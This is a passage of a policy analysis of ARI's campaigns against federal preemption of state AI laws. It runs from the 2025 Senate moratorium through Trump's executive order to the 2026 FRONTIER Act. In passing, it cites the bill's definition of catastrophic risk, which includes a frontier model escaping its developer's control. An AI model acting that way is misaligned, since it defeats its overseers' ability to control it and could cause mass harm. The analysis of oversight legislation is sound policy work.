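Illinois HB 3773 is in the "likely" group. It bars employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. The law is close to a typical example of what the moratorium would have prohibited, because it restricts how businesses use AI and requires them to disclose that use.

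Texas HB 4 is a harder case because it is a general privacy law. One provision lets Texans opt out of profiling, which means fully automated analysis of their personal data, when the results feed into decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Software that scores loan applicants could count as profiling and also meet the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system, so Haykel rated the law as possibly void. A court might have read the moratorium as exempting laws whose main subject was not AI, but he thought that reading conflicted with the moratorium's plain words.

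California SB 896 would probably have survived the moratorium. It sets rules for state agencies' use of generative AI and requires a yearly analysis of the threats such systems pose to critical infrastructure. It governs the state's own conduct, so Haykel did not think it regulated AI in interstate commerce.

These ratings are reasonable but not entirely consistent. Haykel rates the ELVIS Act as only "possibly" void, partly because Tennessee could argue that it closes a gap in an older, general law on the use of people's likenesses. Illinois could have made a similar argument, since HB 3773 amends the state's general Human Rights Act, yet Haykel rates HB 3773 as "likely" void. The paper also uses "voided" for both versions of the moratorium, although the Senate's version would have let a state keep its laws and forgo the money. Still, the paper's main finding about the breadth of the definitions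 is sound. Five of the 16 laws had Republican lead sponsors, which made the paper more useful with the senators who mattered.

ARI also organized Republican politicians in the states. In June it coordinated a letter against the moratorium from 260 state legislators in all 50 states. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them. On June 26 ARI held an online press conference with eight Republican state lawmakers, including Bo Watson, a state senator from Blackburn's state. Pluribus News, which covers state politics, independently confirms ARI's role in both in *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Brandon Guffey of South Carolina, the lead Republican on the letter, told the press conference that if the moratorium passed, his first plan was to pass AI regulations "just to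 challenge it in court".

The petition probably mattered less. It gathered more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks, an average of about 500 per state. MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* makes clear that it was a joint effort with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. Davis claims that Bannon's audience contacted senators 9,000 times on the last day alone. That figure is his own, but a Republican senator is likely to worry more about calls from his party's base on the day of a vote than about names collected weeks earlier.

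Finally, on June 30, more than 130 groups issued a letter attacking the "undue or disproportionate burden" language. ARI is listed fourth among the signers, after the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, Encode and the Young People's Alliance. The letter is the best evidence that ARI affected the outcome. IAPP reported that Blackburn's reversal "appears to have been sparked" by it, and that she backed out when Cruz refused to remove the language. But the letter's central argument closely matches an analysis LawAI had published the night before.

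### Who deserves the credit

ARI has claimed a larger role over time. On the day of the vote, MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI "helped to organize" the two coalitions and "helped to gather" the petitions. ARI later wrote on its success stories page that it "led the campaign to stop" the moratorium, and that the measure would probably have passed without ARI and other advocacy groups.

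The first version is accurate. The claim to have led is much harder to support, because so many others were campaigning too. Forty state attorneys general objected in May, before ARI's letter from legislators. Demand Progress, a technology policy group, organized more than 140 civil society groups. Encode and Common Sense Media helped lead another large letter on June 27, which ARI did not sign. On the same day, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and including Tennessee's, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, also opposed it. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives most of the credit to conservatives like these and does not mention ARI.

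Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the result was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic AI risks, largely agreed with the two men's version. But much of the detail comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer's writer gives the advocacy groups more credit, and thinks Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the efforts of Encode, ARI, LawAI and others.

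These accounts are compatible. The lawyers and advocacy groups gave Blackburn a specific reason to abandon the deal, and the populists made it politically safer for her to do so. Her complaint that the language failed to protect "kids, creators, and conservatives" has traces of both. Nobody outside her office can say which mattered more. She had also been uneasy about the moratorium before any of them called her that day.

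ARI's second claim, that the measure would probably have passed without the advocacy groups, is plausible because the count was close. But it is less certain than it sounds, because the House would also have had to approve the Senate's bill. Inside Privacy reports that the House passed the final bill, without the moratorium, by 218 to 214. Two more Republican defections would have produced a tie and defeated the bill. Greene had already promised to vote no if the moratorium came back, though she might have given way under pressure from Trump, as other Republicans did on other parts of the bill.

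The claim is about the groups together, so it is little evidence of what ARI did on its own. If ARI had stayed out, Common Sense Media and Encode would almost certainly still have written to senators about the loophole. The 130 Republican state legislators would have been harder to replace. The fight depended on a handful of Republican senators, and ARI helped show them that opposing the moratorium was a normal position for a Republican. The governors and attorneys general did this too, and with more authority, so even here ARI's contribution was probably useful rather than decisive.

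### What the Senate rejected

The vote did not mean that senators opposed preemption in general. Blackburn had been willing to accept a pause that spared the laws she cared about, and she said that states should be free to act "until" Congress passed preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy. Young reportedly preferred a shorter moratorium that would end with Trump's term. Carson called freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" a political nonstarter, in line with ARI's conditional view of preemption.

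A Transformer writer bets that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would have passed. The senators and activists who defeated the 2025 version talked mostly about children, musicians and the power of large technology companies. Almost none defended safety rules for frontier models (the most capable systems at a given time), which are central to ARI's concerns about loss of control. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who first proposed the moratorium in the House, said within days of its defeat that the idea was not going away.

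## What happened when preemption came back?

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Congress has passed none of the proposals made since then. President Trump acted without Congress in December 2025, issuing an executive order that ARI had no practical way to block. The latest proposal, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, comes closest to what ARI says it could accept, which is preemption in exchange for federal rules.

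### The defense bill

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add preemption to that year's defense bill, the NDAA. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Neither chamber had passed a version of the bill with such a provision, so Scalise needed the negotiators merging the two versions to add it. Nobody had published a text, and opponents did not know which laws the provision would cover or for how long.

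ARI relied on the same arguments and allies as in the summer. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* reports that ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, called the attempt "the worst kind of backroom politics". ARI's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, also by MacKenzie, reports that more than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter to Congress opposing the attempt, and that faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent their own letters. It does not say who organized the lawmakers' letter.

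On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, "but we're still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Carson credited a public movement that had "clapped back". But preemption had also started from a weaker position than in the summer, because Republicans could no longer use budget reconciliation to get around the 60-vote threshold, and Senate Democrats could have held up the whole bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) describes Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors as "fiercely opposed". With so much resistance in Congress, any separate effect of ARI's campaign is hard to detect.

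### An order that needed no votes

Trump had asked Congress for "one Federal Standard", either in the defense bill or in a separate bill. On December 11, nine days after Scalise's retreat, he signed an executive order instead. According to *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws worth challenging. It directed all agencies to look for ways to withhold discretionary grants from states that regulated AI too heavily. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to write rules and guidance that might supersede state laws on AI disclosures and truthfulness. The only state law the order named was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already delayed.

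Preemption was again tied to the broadband program that Ted Cruz had used for the moratorium. States would have about $21 billion left over after paying for their internet projects, Broadband Breakfast reported, and an earlier draft of the order would have denied that money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

ARI's methods were of little use against the executive order. In the summer, opponents of preemption had needed to win over a few Republican senators, but a president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers without a vote in Congress. Congress could have passed a law to stop the order, but Trump could have vetoed it, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

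The order cannot cancel state laws by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and an agency needs legal authority to withhold a grant. Bateman wrote that most legal commentators expected the administration to struggle in court, and his colleague Alasdair Phillips-Robins thought the cases could take years. Because states are the defendants, the main work of resisting the order falls to their attorneys general rather than to a lobbying group.

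An order like this can have an effect even if no court upholds it. Phillips-Robins expected some Republican state legislators to drop AI bills to avoid a fight with the administration. According to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, the administration had also "worked to quash" child-protection measures in Utah and Florida by March 2026, and Republican state lawmakers pushed back. If that account is right, the administration went further than the order suggested. Scott Singer, another Carnegie analyst, had read the order as leaving states more room on child safety.

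### The March framework

The order also required the White House to prepare legislation. In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws and create a "sandbox" in which AI companies would be exempt from some federal regulations. It also recommended that Congress not create "open-ended" liability for harm to children.

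"This is Mad Max for the AI industry," Carson said. He later argued in an op-ed that the framework broke Trump's December promise to protect children, creators and communities while overriding the states. Rocco's *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids* quotes him calling the framework "an abdication of responsibility".

The comparison to Mad Max goes too far, because by ARI's own summary the framework would have applied existing child-privacy protections and general laws to AI. Carson's complaint about new harms is fairer, because the framework would have stopped states from writing rules for those harms while offering little federal substitute. The recommendations to Congress had no legal force, but Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, presents the next proposal as a response to them.

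### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Four other House members, two from each party, supported it. The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

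Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have required large developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office also acknowledged that the bill would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content.

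ARI had started campaigning before the draft came out. Over the previous month, ARI, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, Design It For Us and Massachusetts Indivisible had gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. That week ARI also launched advertisements in the state urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Trahan was a sensible target because having her, a Democrat, as co-author made the bill bipartisan. But the campaign's message did not allow for the kind of preemption that ARI's 2025 white paper had been willing to consider.

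Later in June ARI hosted a press conference and released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes the letter at length. The signers complained that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". They listed laws on discrimination, privacy, and models trained on copyrighted work or child abuse material. They also expected technology companies to use the preemption clause to challenge laws in court that it was never meant to cover.

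The draft did supply a framework for catastrophic risk, so the complaint that it lacked one was wrong there. The complaint was largely right about the training-data law, because rules about catastrophes would not help a musician find out whether a company had trained on their songs. The fear of lawsuits was also reasonable, because "development" and "use" are hard to separate. For example, if a state bans biased hiring software, an employer can comply by not buying it, but the developer may have to retrain the model.

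### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. It is a revised version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions, and its preemption clause covers far fewer laws.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not regulate | The development of AI models | Developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, mainly about catastrophic risk |
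| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| What states could still regulate | Use and deployment | Use and deployment, harms to minors, the state's own use of AI, and anything covered by general laws |
| State laws the sponsors identified | Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, plus California rules on training data and watermarks | Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois |
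| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain behavior by the model, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three preempted areas. Some of the laws in question already exist, which makes the word "new" awkward, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) states that the clause is aimed at those laws.

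The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". This outside assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

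In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson was "pleased" that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns, but then listed remaining objections.

Carson's best point is about timing. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would bind states as soon as the bill became law. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire compliance auditors. Carson predicts that the market for verifiers will take "years" to set up. Even if he is wrong, the text allows a year in which states could not enforce their own versions of these duties and the federal ones had not begun. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements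 were ready, a change Congress could make in one sentence.

Carson also warned that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers. The section on incident reporting gives this warning some support. It covers reports to a government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to catastrophic risks or frontier models, and the bill counts anyone who builds an AI model as a developer. If a state required the maker of a diagnostic tool to report errors that injured patients, the company could argue that the bill preempts that requirement. A court might well disagree, since the examples in the text are things like stolen model weights and loss of control, but the state would have to defend the requirement in court.

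The missing end date is more of a trade-off. A three-year limit would have forced Congress to revisit the question. States would now lose a narrower set of powers, but they would lose them until Congress chose to give them back. ARI also objected that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

Carson's last criticism was that AI companies would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks. The bill does not require government approval before release, so companies would make the first decision. But the Commerce Secretary could override it by suspending a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable 90-day periods. Carson credited the bill for this power.

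Some of ARI's usual allies viewed the bill more favorably. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had helped expose the loophole in the 2025 compromise, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, found it "meaningfully better" than the draft that Encode and ARI had campaigned against in Massachusetts, though both he and Bullock still wanted changes.

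### The case for one national standard

The sponsors argue that a few companies build frontier models for the whole country and should answer to one set of rules. Trahan promises those companies "a single, clear national standard to build on" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had defended the June draft with the 2025 argument that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China, according to the same office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

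Industry groups want a national standard too. TechNet, which represents technology executives, called for a federal framework for judging security risks and described the broader June draft as "a constructive starting point". Businesses that are not developing frontier models have a different worry, the cost of inconsistent state laws. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which called for temporary preemption in January, argued that start-ups cannot absorb that cost as large firms can.

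That argument fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act. A start-up might have to publish a summary of its training data, but it is unlikely to spend $1 billion on AI development. For frontier models, the patchwork is also smaller than "fifty different state laws" implies. The sponsors name three statutes in their summary and call them "closely related", and the Carnegie analysts had noticed that New York was moving toward California's approach. The better reason for a federal law is that the federal government can do things states cannot do well, such as license verifiers nationwide or halt a model everywhere at once. But Congress could create those powers without preempting state laws. Preemption is in the bill mainly because companies and many Republicans want it.

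### Did ARI's pressure narrow the bill?

The sponsors clearly narrowed the clause in response to criticism. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, credits "seven weeks of stakeholder feedback", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". Neither statement mentions ARI. A later release from Trahan's office, which Capitol Releases republished, ties the change to a different group, Public Knowledge. The group had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, offered to work with the sponsors, and then endorsed the revised bill.

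Politicians have little reason to thank a group that has been running advertisements against them, so ARI's absence from these releases does not prove much. The timing is consistent with ARI having had influence, and the exceptions for minors and for general laws address some of the points ARI's state lawmakers had raised. But many others also objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, which may have been a bigger problem for Trahan than petitions.

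ARI probably added to the pressure, and its ads may have made it politically harder for Trahan to keep the broad clause. There is no good evidence that she would have kept it without them. Carson attributed the changes to concerns raised by "public interest groups" in general.

### The states and the next Congress

In September 2026 ARI expanded its state work, announcing new staff to track bills in all 50 states and advise legislators on frontier AI and on threats to workers and families. "The state arena can no longer be treated as a secondary front," Carson said in Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026), pointing out that industry was already investing heavily there. He wanted state laws to be "durable and constitutionally sound", which matters more when the Justice Department has orders to look for laws to challenge.

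The plan also gives ARI work to do while Congress is deadlocked, but part of that work depends on the deadlock continuing. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, states could no longer write many of the frontier safety rules that ARI's new staff are supposed to help with. The act would threaten their work on jobs and children much less.

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Lori Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). McDaniel (2026),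 in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path.

On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. ARI objected to the July version, and it won't be clear which objections still apply until the full text is released. This Congress has very little time left to pass the bill.

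Democrats are due to control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. A moratorium on state laws with no federal rules attached, like the one proposed in 2025, now looks very unlikely. Preemption in exchange for federal rules is more plausible, because Democrats who want safety rules for frontier models will probably still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. ARI would then have to decide how much state authority to give up for a federal law. Trump's executive order does not depend on who controls Congress.
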